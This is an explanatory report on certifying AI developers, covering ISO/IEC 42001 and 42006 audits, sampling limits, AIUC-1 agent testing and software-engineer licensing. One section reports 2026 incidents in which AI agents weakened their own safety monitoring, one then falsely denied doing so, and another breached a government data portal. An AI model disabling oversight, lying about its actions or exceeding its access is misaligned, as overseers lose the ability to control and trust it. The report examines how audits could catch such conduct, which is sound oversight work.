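# Certification of AI developers and ISO-style compliance review

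## What a certificate is and what can be certified

In certification, an outside body examines a person, company, process or product against a written standard and attests in writing that it meets the standard. Independent examiners certify household appliances for their energy use, food workers for their knowledge of hygiene and factories for their quality management. Certification is still new in AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field and found seven programmes, some of which had not been put into practice. There is still no agreement on whether an examiner of an AI developer should assess the engineers' knowledge, the company's procedures, the code or the finished system.

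The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that something meets stated requirements. The demonstration can be made by a first, second or third party. The first party makes or supplies the thing, and a second party wants to use it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A statement that the requirements are met is called a certification if a third party issues it and a declaration if the supplier does. A consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still counts as the first party. An AI company that pays contractors to attack its own model, directs their work and publishes the result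 has therefore carried out a first-party assessment.

### From the standard to the certificate

ISO writes standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, but does not certify companies against them. Its website states that it "does not perform certification or issue certificates", and it lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate got it from a certification body, usually a private firm, which examined the company and signed the certificate. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the public is confused because the certificate bears the certification body's name and logo but cites an ISO number, so readers conclude that ISO issued it.

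An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. It is usually a national organisation, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada. For bodies that certify management systems, it uses the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies have their own standard too, but no higher body checks them against it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that an accreditation body attests to its own compliance and other accreditation bodies then evaluate it as peers. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older bodies, has overseen this system and the arrangement by which countries accept one another's accredited certificates.

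A certification body may work without accreditation, and ISO tells buyers that this alone does not make it disreputable. Some ISO standards, such as ISO 26000 on social responsibility, offer only guidance. When ISO 26000 appeared in November 2010, the international forum of accreditation bodies resolved that there would be no accredited certification to it and that any certificate would be a misuse of the standard (resolution reproduced by the American standards institute, ANSI, 2010). ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, does set requirements that a company can fail to meet.

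A buyer also needs to read the scope of a certificate, meaning what the examiner covered. A certificate for a company's AI help desk gives no information about the laboratory where the company trains its models. A certificate can become outdated, so in a well-run scheme the certification body returns at intervals to repeat some of its checks, a process called surveillance. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the standard.

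### Licences, audits, evaluations and declarations

An activity that requires a licence is illegal without one, whereas a company that lacks a certificate may lose only customers. The examination could be the same for both, and a legislature turns a certificate into a licence by forbidding the activity to anyone without one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered both for AI in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It thought a voluntary certificate could help people navigate the market if the examination was rigorous and independent. It treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, and thought requiring it for all AI systems would be impractical. Commenters were divided. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models, while an advocate for start-ups warned of a "regulatory moat" around companies already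 in the market.

An auditor gathers evidence, judges how far it satisfies stated criteria, and reports findings, which may be very poor. A certificate also requires someone to decide that the evidence is sufficient and sign a statement saying so.

People also confuse certificates with model evaluations, which test what a model does, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions or how well it finds flaws in software. A test yields a measurement, which can support a certificate only once somebody has set a passing result, and lawmakers have mostly not done this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found safety testing in 21 provisions of law, guidance and policy. Across the tests it catalogued, the great majority of provisions named a test but left out the threshold, the benchmark and the conditions of failure.

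A supplier's own declaration is the cheapest form of assurance and is often good enough. Carnahan and Phelps recommend it where a fault would do little harm, where the law punishes false claims, or where somebody can remove a bad product from the market. The last condition holds for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but the developer has no way to recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

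### Four things an examiner can certify

A certificate for a person attests to knowledge or skill. Finland's online course Elements of AI gives one to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on the questions they attempt. More than 500,000 people had signed up by 2021. It is a civics course and is not meant to train professionals. Queen's University in Canada offered executives a certificate after two days, which Cihon and colleagues considered too short to learn much. Even a much harder exam would not show whether an engineer's employer gives her the time and authority to apply what she has learned.

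Companies usually have a management system certified, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which they control some part of their work. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this idea to AI. An examiner checks whether the company has a method for finding risks and whether it uses that method. The certificate does not show whether any particular model is safe, because a company could in principle keep thorough records about an unsafe one.

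A development process, the steps by which a team turns data and code into a release, is narrower. The nearest AI example among the early schemes is the "Turing Certification" that Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed in 2018. Outside auditors would have checked a company, its development processes and the resulting systems, but nobody had enacted the scheme by 2021. An examiner who approves a process still has to ask whether the team followed it for the model now on sale, and whether following it produces safe models.

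In 2020, Malta's government began offering to certify AI products, each for one particular use. In most cases the system needed a "harness", which is software that controls how it behaves in specified kinds of failure, and a "forensic node", which logs its activity on equipment inside Malta. Applicants also had to describe their development process and name a responsible administrator, so reviewers would have seen much more than the product. No developer had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote about the scheme. It is unclear how long any product certificate stays accurate, because developers update AI systems constantly and a customer may put a certified system to a use that nobody examined.

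### The gap that certificates are meant to close

The usual explanation for why developers pay for certification is that outsiders cannot see how carefully they work. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on the management literature, divide this into two problems. Buyers have to pick a good supplier from among many, then check that the supplier keeps its promises. A supplier that knows more than its customers can profit from their ignorance at both stages.

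Cihon and colleagues use the term "credence attributes" for qualities that outsiders can detect only by collecting enough cases. For example, an organisation with data on thousands of hiring decisions could perhaps tell whether a hiring system is biased, although a single rejected applicant could not. They use "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that no amount of outside observation reveals. These include whether a developer tested its system thoroughly before release, and most of what people mean by a careful developer. Certification sends an assessor into the organisation to check. It should also change behaviour, because careful developers can get credit for their care and careless ones risk exposure.

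The argument is strongest for things that the developer knows and the public does not. It is weaker for things that nobody knows yet, which matter a great deal with AI because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. An examiner who only collects what the developer already knows will miss them. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives a reason to expect this of certifiers. In its theoretical model, the most profitable efficient strategy for a certifier without competitors is to draw out everything sellers already know about their quality while restricting the supply of new evidence. The model is not specific to AI and has only one certifier, so it is at most a warning for AI.

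Cihon and colleagues describe two common ways for certification to fail. In one, which they call symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate holder does not do what the certificate attests. The AI version is "ethics washing", in which a company publishes ethical principles and ignores them. The remedies are fairly well known. Assessors should return regularly and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The assessment should not be so burdensome that it deters good companies, and companies that fail it should face significant consequences.

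The other failure, means-ends decoupling, is harder to fix. The holder does everything the standard requires, but the problem remains because the standard requires the wrong things. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe that covers the cord but not the heating element. For AI, Cihon and colleagues worry about criteria that impose one approach everywhere, criteria that reduce one harm by causing another (for instance, improving performance by using more energy), and criteria so rigid that they block a better solution. They would prefer schemes that work on a company's internal culture. That may be wise, but assessors can detect a faked checklist more easily than a faked culture, so focusing on culture can make the first failure more likely.

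Someone also has to decide what a certificate should require. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and companies, observed that early drafts of AI management standards either deliberately left "responsible" development undefined or defined it in detail that might not match what governments and the public want. The group wanted governments to set the goals. It described the market for AI certification as almost ready but not yet operating.

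As evidence that certification can work, Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. The studies found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices in place and that companies with such practices performed better. These findings are encouraging, but they are correlations, and well-run companies may simply have been quicker to apply.

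The seven AI certification programmes of 2021 certified systems, individuals or organisations, but none certified the management of a process. This gap fits the theory poorly, because how a team built a system is a leading example of something outsiders cannot see. ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled part of the gap, at the level of the whole company. Cihon and colleagues also rated the existing kinds of programme. Self-certification, their name for a supplier's declaration, scored poorly on whether the symbol matched the substance, as did certificates for individuals, whose knowledge soon goes out of date. Certificates for organisations scored well because auditors could use established methods. No kind of programme scored above middling for achieving its purpose. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on the literature, public documents and three interviews.

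### What a pass tells a buyer

Suppose that 80% of developers are sound, meaning they meet the standard, and that sound developers pass the examination 95% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. Out of 100 developers, 76 sound ones (95% of 80) and 10 unsound ones (50% of 20) pass. A buyer can therefore be about 88% (76/86) confident that a certified developer is sound, compared with 80% before the examination.

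If the examination is laxer and unsound developers pass 90% of the time, they collect 18 certificates instead of 10. The buyer's confidence is then 76/94, or about 81%, and the certificate has added almost nothing to it. The table also includes a strict examination for comparison.

| Unsound developers that pass | Certificates per 100 developers | Certificates held by unsound developers | Chance that a certified developer is sound | Chance that a rejected developer is sound |
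|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 1 | 99% | 17% |
| 50% | 86 | 10 | 88% | 29% |
| 90% | 94 | 18 | 81% | 67% |

Sound developers pass at the same rate in every row, so the whole difference comes from how often the examiner catches unsound ones. That rate is also the hardest number to find out, because a certification body can count the applicants it passes but learns which of them were unsound only if something later goes wrong. The last column shows another drawback of a lax examination. It rejects few developers, and two-thirds of those are sound ones that failed by chance.

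The buyer's confidence also depends on how many developers are sound to begin with. If only half were, a buyer could be about 66% confident in a developer that passed the middle examination and 51% confident in one that passed the lax one. These percentages all refer to soundness as the standard defines it. If a standard for an appliance covers the cord but not the heating element, a buyer can be 99% confident that the appliance meets the standard without knowing whether the heating element is safe.

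### How rare outside assessment still is

Most AI rules do not call for an outside examiner. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The study did not cover the United States or China. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, spread across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some texts let the developer choose. The counts do not measure how many assessments take place.

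Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act, require the model's developer to evaluate it. The EU rule obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them against attack, but it does not require a third party. When third parties are involved, it is usually at certification, after development has finished. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November assessment of 24 countries, similarly found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance.

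The most explicit scheme for third-party certification that Schwab and colleagues found belongs to the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data-protection law. Its Regulation 10 has applied since September 2023 to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. According to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023), nobody may use such a system commercially for high-risk processing unless certification requirements exist and the system complies with them. For those uses, the certificate works as a licence. The data-protection commissioner accredits the certification bodies under powers the office already had, so the scheme grew out of privacy law. It covers only systems that process personal data, and only in one free zone.

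Developing a pool of accredited certifiers took longer than writing the regulation. In November 2025, more than two years after the regulation came into force, an announcement for Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025) described a privacy consultancy as the only external body accredited to certify under it. The centre was still consulting on its rules the following summer. According to the law firm Hadef & Partners, the proposals, open for comment until 18 July 2026, would amend Regulation 10 and add a separate regulation on accreditation and certification.

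## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI systems, from a sole trader to a public authority. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is the Indian edition and has the same text. A company must set its own limits on what a model may do and how often it may be wrong, because the standard sets none. It must write these limits down, follow them and check that it has done so. An outside auditor then compares the company's conduct with the standard and with the company's own rules.

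### The clauses and the controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Suppose a software company has 60 AI projects, one of which is a customer-service agent that can pay refunds. Clause 4 requires the company to determine what its AI systems are for, its role in each (such as developer, supplier or customer) and who has a stake in them. It must then decide what the management system covers. If the system covers only part of the company, the "top management" responsible for it is whoever runs that part.

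Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and make somebody responsible for meeting the standard. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment. Clause 7 covers resources, skills and records, and requires the company to decide what competence its staff need and keep evidence that they have it. Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans and repeats its risk assessments at set intervals and whenever something significant changes. The company is the first to decide which changes are significant, and this decision matters a lot for a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

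Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a periodic review by top management. Clause 10 covers failures to meet a requirement, which the standard calls nonconformities. The company must correct each one, find its cause, look for similar cases and keep a record of what it did.

Annex A adds 38 controls, meaning measures that change a risk, under nine headings such as data, suppliers, the system's life cycle and information for users. One control requires a process for recording where data came from, and others require a deployment plan and a channel through which staff can raise concerns. Many controls require the company to "define and document" something without specifying its content. The control on testing, which is typical, requires the company to define its test measures and specify criteria for using them, so a company with undemanding criteria can satisfy it. Annex B gives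 fuller guidance, for example on setting acceptable error rates, but a company may adapt that guidance and need not justify ignoring it.

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same clause numbers as ISO's other recent management standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already has a security certificate can reuse its internal audits, its document control and part of its risk assessment, which makes ISO/IEC 42001 cheaper to adopt. The overlap probably also explains why the firms that certify AI management so often certify information security too.

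### Risks, impacts and the list of controls

The risk assessment in clause 6 has a fixed order. The company first sets criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. For the refund agent, it might tolerate a small monthly sum in mistaken refunds but no disclosure of one customer's data to another. It then identifies risks that could affect its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for the company, individuals and society, and judges how likely each risk is. Finally, it compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The method must be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

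Next the company chooses controls for the risks and checks them against Annex A for any it has missed. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. Because each company sets its own criteria, two companies could run the same agent with the same failure rate and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Both could be certified, provided the stricter company acted on its conclusion.

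The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. For example, the refund agent might more often turn down people who write in a second language. An assessment of business risk alone might overlook this because it could cost the company almost nothing. The company must document the results of the impact assessment and take them into account in the risk assessment, but it can choose whether to show them to outsiders.

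The company then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. It may exclude an Annex A control if its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. It may also add controls of its own. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can therefore cover quite different sets of controls, so a buyer who wants to know what a certificate means should ask for the statement. But the company only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

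### One certification from application to renewal

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies uses a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, to examine bodies that want to certify AI management systems. The checklist reproduces the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1) and the additions for AI, so it shows fairly precisely what certification should involve.

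The software company applies to a certification body, which it will pay, and states the scope it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and any consultant who helped it prepare. The certification body checks that it has competent staff for the job and may decline the application. Before the audit, the certification body must also find out whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how its controls work. If the auditors need this material to do their work, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access, but no rule requires them to read source code in every audit.

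In Stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents, including the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They then judge whether the company is ready and write a report. This typically takes one or two days, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025). Sigman has direct experience as an auditor at Schellman, an American certification body, but also a commercial interest, because Schellman sells these audits.

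In Stage 2, which takes one to three weeks, the auditors interview staff, watch procedures and examine records to see whether the company follows its own policies. For the refund agent, they might ask to see the approval for the last update and then ask the engineer who made it what happened. Interviews and observation matter because a company can write an approval record after the fact.

The auditors grade each nonconformity they find as major or minor. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, as when the company has never carried out the impact assessments that its policy requires. A missing date on a single assessment would be minor. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only needs to accept the company's plan for fixing it. For a major one, it must verify the correction before it grants the certificate, and if it cannot do so within six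 months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The auditors may not suggest causes or solutions, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit.

People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits. The first must take place within twelve months of the decision. Surveillance audits always cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, but only some of the other areas. According to Sigman, auditors concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and sample the Annex A controls. To renew, the company undergoes another full audit before the three years are up.

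A certification body can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit. A suspension should rarely last more than six months, after which the body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope. A reduced scope can leave the company with a valid certificate for everything except the activity that caused the problem, so a buyer needs to check the current scope statement.

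### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general rules cover every kind of management system, from food safety to office security. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006), published in July 2025, adds rules for those who audit AI.

An auditor needs education equivalent to a university degree and four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. She also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the law on AI. These minimums are sensible for checking a management system, but judging whether a frontier developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good takes far more expertise, and a certification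 body would need to bring in specialists.

Experienced lead auditors were scarce when the standard appeared. An auditor should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits before leading a team, but ISO/IEC 42006 lets three information-security audits count instead during a transition of up to two years after the year of publication. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor's experience may therefore come entirely from information-security audits.

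The time an audit takes depends first on the number of people involved. Ireland's national standards authority, NSAI, sets a base time from the number of employees who work on any part of the AI life cycle, then adjusts it by percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how much management there is to examine but a poorer guide to danger, because a small team can train or deploy a very capable model. The percentage adjustments have to account for that risk.

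The ban on consulting is the strictest of the additions. Under the general rules, a certification body may not advise anybody on management systems or carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to advice on information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids a certification body from evading the rule by calling an internal audit an inspection or an assessment. Auditors may still teach public courses, as long as they give only generic, publicly available information. The certification body may not outsource the audit to another organisation, and it needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

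### What a sample can miss

Every audit report has to carry a disclaimer that the auditors saw only a sample of the available information. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that 3 of the software company's 60 projects break its own rules, because their teams release updates without the approval that the policy requires. The auditor picks 8 projects at random. She misses all three offenders only if they are all among the 52 projects that she leaves out. The chance that the first is among them is 52/60. If it is, the chance for the next is 51/59, and then 50/58 for the last:

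52/60 × 51/59 × 50/58 ≈ 0.65

So the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if she examines her 8 projects perfectly. She would have to examine 38 of the 60 to bring that chance below 5%. If only one project breaks the rules, she misses it 87% of the time, which is worrying when a single project could do great harm.

Repeated visits make the auditor more likely to find an offender. If she checks 8 new projects at each of the two surveillance audits, she will have seen 24 by the time the certificate is due for renewal, and the chance that she has missed all three offenders falls to about 21%. This assumes that the three teams keep breaking the rules and that no team cleans up its project after learning that it will be audited.

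Sampling the riskiest projects can help more than sampling more often. Suppose that 15 of the 60 projects can spend money or read customers' data, and that all three noncompliant projects are among them. An auditor who draws her 8 projects from those 15 has only an 8% chance of missing all three. But she would certainly miss them if they were among the 45 projects that looked harmless. Either way, the company supplies the list of 60, and she cannot draw a project that is not on it.

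### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, had certified its AI management system. The announcement presents the certificate as independent validation of a framework for finding and reducing risks. It names no products, sites or activities, and it refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. In a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials and refers users of its consumer products to a different article. This division suggests that the certificate's scope may follow product lines, though only the scope statement can settle that. Neither the announcement nor the help article states whether the auditors examined the training of new models.

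Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (a document tool) and Transcribe (a speech tool). Its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. That is a good result, but the audit would also have produced no findings if its sample had missed every problem.

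Oracle has certificates from Schellman for several separate AI management systems, each covering a group of services. This is a reasonable way for a large company to organise the work, but it makes "Oracle is certified" too vague to help customers, who need to know whether the service they buy is covered.

OpenAI may well have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its own pages do not establish that it does. Under the heading "Our accreditations", OpenAI states that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models, which would be a far wider scope than Amazon's. However, a company can maintain a management system without having it certified, and the same page uses "certifications" for the company's security and privacy standards but not for ISO/IEC 42001. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which standards apply to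 each of eight business products and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certifications, all for security or privacy.

Amazon and Anthropic were both certified before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so their first auditors had only the general rules to follow. Sigman also recalls that one organisation claimed to have the first certificate before ISO and IEC had published the final text of ISO/IEC 42001. Customers should therefore check whether the certification body is accredited for that standard. As part of accreditation, an accreditation body watches the certification body carry out an audit.

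### The agent incidents of 2026

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so these cases cannot show that certification failed, but they are a good test of what an audit under the standard would detect at a company like OpenAI.

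An auditor would have had to look at records of what the agents did to notice anything, including records of agents the company was only testing or using internally. She would also have needed the list of systems each agent could reach, the history of changes to the monitoring software, and the company's internal incident reports. The standard requires some of this.

Logging comes first because without logs there is no record to examine. The relevant Annex A control requires event logs at least while a system is in use, and it lets the company decide whether to keep them in earlier phases. An agent that escapes from a test environment may not be "in use" in this sense. A careful company would log its tests anyway, but an auditor could not require this based on the control's wording alone.

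The control on operation covers monitoring of the system and its performance. Under its guidance, the company should also identify security threats specific to AI. The guidance gives three examples, all attacks on the model: corrupting the training data, stealing the model, and working backwards from the model to the data behind it. The list is open-ended, so a company can add the threat that its own agent will attack something or switch off a monitor. By 2026 any serious risk assessment at an agent developer should have included that threat. An auditor could object if it did not, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires her to check that the company has identified the controls it needs for its risks. But she would have to know about the threat to object, and one year of work related to AI may not be enough to learn about it.

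Clause 10 is the most helpful part of the standard. If the company has a rule that agents must stay inside their assigned environment, an agent that leaves it causes a nonconformity. The company must then find the cause and determine whether similar cases exist, which is the right response to the first of 19 incidents. The auditor can demand the records. But a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so the same event does not count as one if the company never wrote the rule.

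The standard is weaker on telling other people about incidents. It requires a plan for communicating incidents to the system's users, but the injured party is not necessarily a user. Information Age reported, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), that an agent breached a government's data portal in June and the government did not hear of it until September. The guidance also mentions other interested parties and public authorities, but mainly in reference to duties the company already has under laws and contracts.

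A certified company must also tell its certification body promptly about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in NABCB's checklist are changes of ownership, key staff, scope and procedures, with no mention of incidents. A company could argue that it need not report an escaped agent because the escape was a technical fault and its management system was working as designed. The auditor would then learn of the escape only from press reports or by asking at the next yearly visit.

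An auditor would probably have found these incidents only if OpenAI had already found and recorded them. Audits are still useful here, because staff have more reason to keep an incident file if an outsider will ask to see it. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. But this requirement refers to incidents with serious negative effects on people, so it may not cover an agent that disables a monitor but hasn't hurt anyone.

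### Process and behaviour

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that certifying a company's processes reveals little about how its models behave. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on a distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance, and technology audits, which examine the properties of its systems. They consider each incomplete without the other and complain that the two groups of researchers hardly talk to each other. Their method involves interviewing everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and examining the data, models and test results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method, with favourable early results.

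Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they rely on the widely held view that a better process causes a better system, and do not try to show it. They note that a proper test would mean following many systems in different fields over a long period. Anyone who defends a process certificate as evidence of safe models relies on the same assumption.

The usual reply is that process is what an outsider can examine when products change quickly. A developer may release several models between yearly audits, and each test result applies only to the version tested. The company's process for deciding whether a model is ready for release changes more slowly, so an auditor who finds it sound has learned something about future models. An auditor can also examine a process without predicting everything a model might do, which is impossible.

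This argument supports auditing processes, but it doesn't justify auditing only processes. A sound release process includes tests, and the auditor could check what the tests found as well as whether the company ran them. The rules leave more room for this than the objection suggests. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors have to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. If one objective is that the company's agent should leave its permitted systems in no more than one in a million tasks, the auditors must ask for the measured rate. But the company chooses the objectives, which need to be measurable only "if practicable", so a company that fears the answer can choose vaguer ones.

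ISO/IEC also expects certificates for AI management to serve as one part of product certification. A product certifier could accept the management certificate instead of repeating the same checks, and spend its time on the product. But the management certificate must include a statement that it gives no right to label products, processes or services. It also doesn't show that the company obeys the law, because the audit is not a legal one. The European Union's AI Act relies on a separate quality-management standard.

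### Do certified companies perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have tracked certified companies for long, so the best evidence comes from older management standards. Under ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on the environment, a company also sets its own targets and an auditor checks its system for pursuing them.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, compared nearly a thousand Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, workforce and wages grew faster. Safety, which is not the standard's purpose, improved less clearly. Injury rates at work fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

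Part of the commercial gain may come from the certificate itself. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King, in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), found that certified American factories grew faster, and that the effect was larger where buyers had a harder time learning about suppliers. This is consistent with customers rewarding the certificate as a sign of quality. The finding gives companies a reason to apply, but it is little evidence that certification improves their products.

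The strongest evidence of a real effect concerns pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. The difference remained after they accounted for each site's earlier emissions and legal compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner sites may be more likely to apply. Such corrections are never perfect, but this is better evidence than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms. It suggests that a management standard can reduce emissions without setting a limit on them.

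The finding may not carry over to AI. A factory manager who wants to cut emissions generally knows how to measure them and what would reduce them, so a system that makes her pay attention can do a lot of good. An AI developer that pays close attention may still not know how to stop an agent from misreading its instructions. The study also had emissions data that did not come from the certification bodies. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need someone other than the auditors to count harmful incidents at both certified and uncertified developers.

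### AIUC-1: tests tied to insurance

A private standard called AIUC-1 certifies a particular AI agent rather than how a company manages AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, wrote the standard and connects it with insurance against the losses that agents cause. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing data or taking an action that it should refuse. They repeat the tests while the certificate is valid because the agent changes.

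For the refund agent, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the company had a procedure for testing the agent against fraud and whether the team had followed it. An AIUC-1 tester would try to get a fraudulent refund from the agent. The test result would be much more informative about that agent this quarter, but would reveal almost nothing about the company's other 59 projects or what the engineers will do next year.

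Insurance could supply the feedback that ordinary certification lacks, because an insurer receives a claim when a certified agent does damage. Over time it can learn which tests predict losses and drop the rest. It can also lose money if it passes a bad agent. This works best for frequent, moderate losses such as mistaken refunds or leaked records. It works badly for very rare disasters, since there are no past claims to learn from and the damage could far exceed what the policy pays. An insurer also has little reason to care about harm for which its customer can't be held liable. And while the market is young, a company that both writes the standard and earns money from the policies may be tempted to pass too many agents, because premiums arrive before claims.

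## Licensing individual engineers: the software precedent and the proposals for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide what its engineers must know, and AIUC-1 testers examine an agent without meeting the people who built it. Licensing applies to individual engineers. In the United States, a state can forbid anyone without a professional engineer (PE) licence to design a public bridge, and it can revoke the licence of an engineer who does the work badly. Some lawyers and engineers want the same for people who build AI. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but hardly anyone applied.

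### Texas, the ACM and the national exam

The usual route to a professional engineer (PE) licence starts with an accredited four-year degree and an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering. After four years of work, the candidate takes a second exam in her field. She may then put her seal on design documents, which makes her legally answerable for them. Nearly every state exempts engineers employed by companies from licensing. Knight and Leveson reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) that about 40% of civil engineers held a licence in 2001, but only 10% of electrical engineers, who seldom have to seal documents.

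Since 1937, Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for licence holders. In June 1998 its licensing board added software engineering as a speciality. There was no software exam, so applicants needed an exam waiver, which required at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. Bagert (2002), in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, found 44 licensed software engineers in the board's records in May 2002. Bagert had advised the board and thought the scheme was going smoothly. Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, had been sceptical from the start. They were relieved that the scheme had "practically no effect" and reported that none of their students had asked about it in four years.

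The Texas board had asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, and the IEEE Computer Society to help define an exam. In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing, which it considered premature and not a solution to unreliable software. A year later the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too devoted to licensing. The council worried that the public would take a licence as an assurance that the holder could produce reliable software, and it thought the field knew too little to give that assurance.

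Knight and Leveson chaired an ACM task force that unanimously reached the same conclusion for safety-critical software. Some of its objections were specific to the PE system. Candidates would have had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and the exemption for company employees would have covered virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical code. A new kind of licence could avoid both problems, but other objections are harder to avoid. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam. They had also stopped using questions that required judgement to grade, because candidates brought legal challenges to their marks, so each question needed one demonstrably correct answer. And since employers were desperate for programmers, nobody would have accepted an exam that failed large numbers of them.

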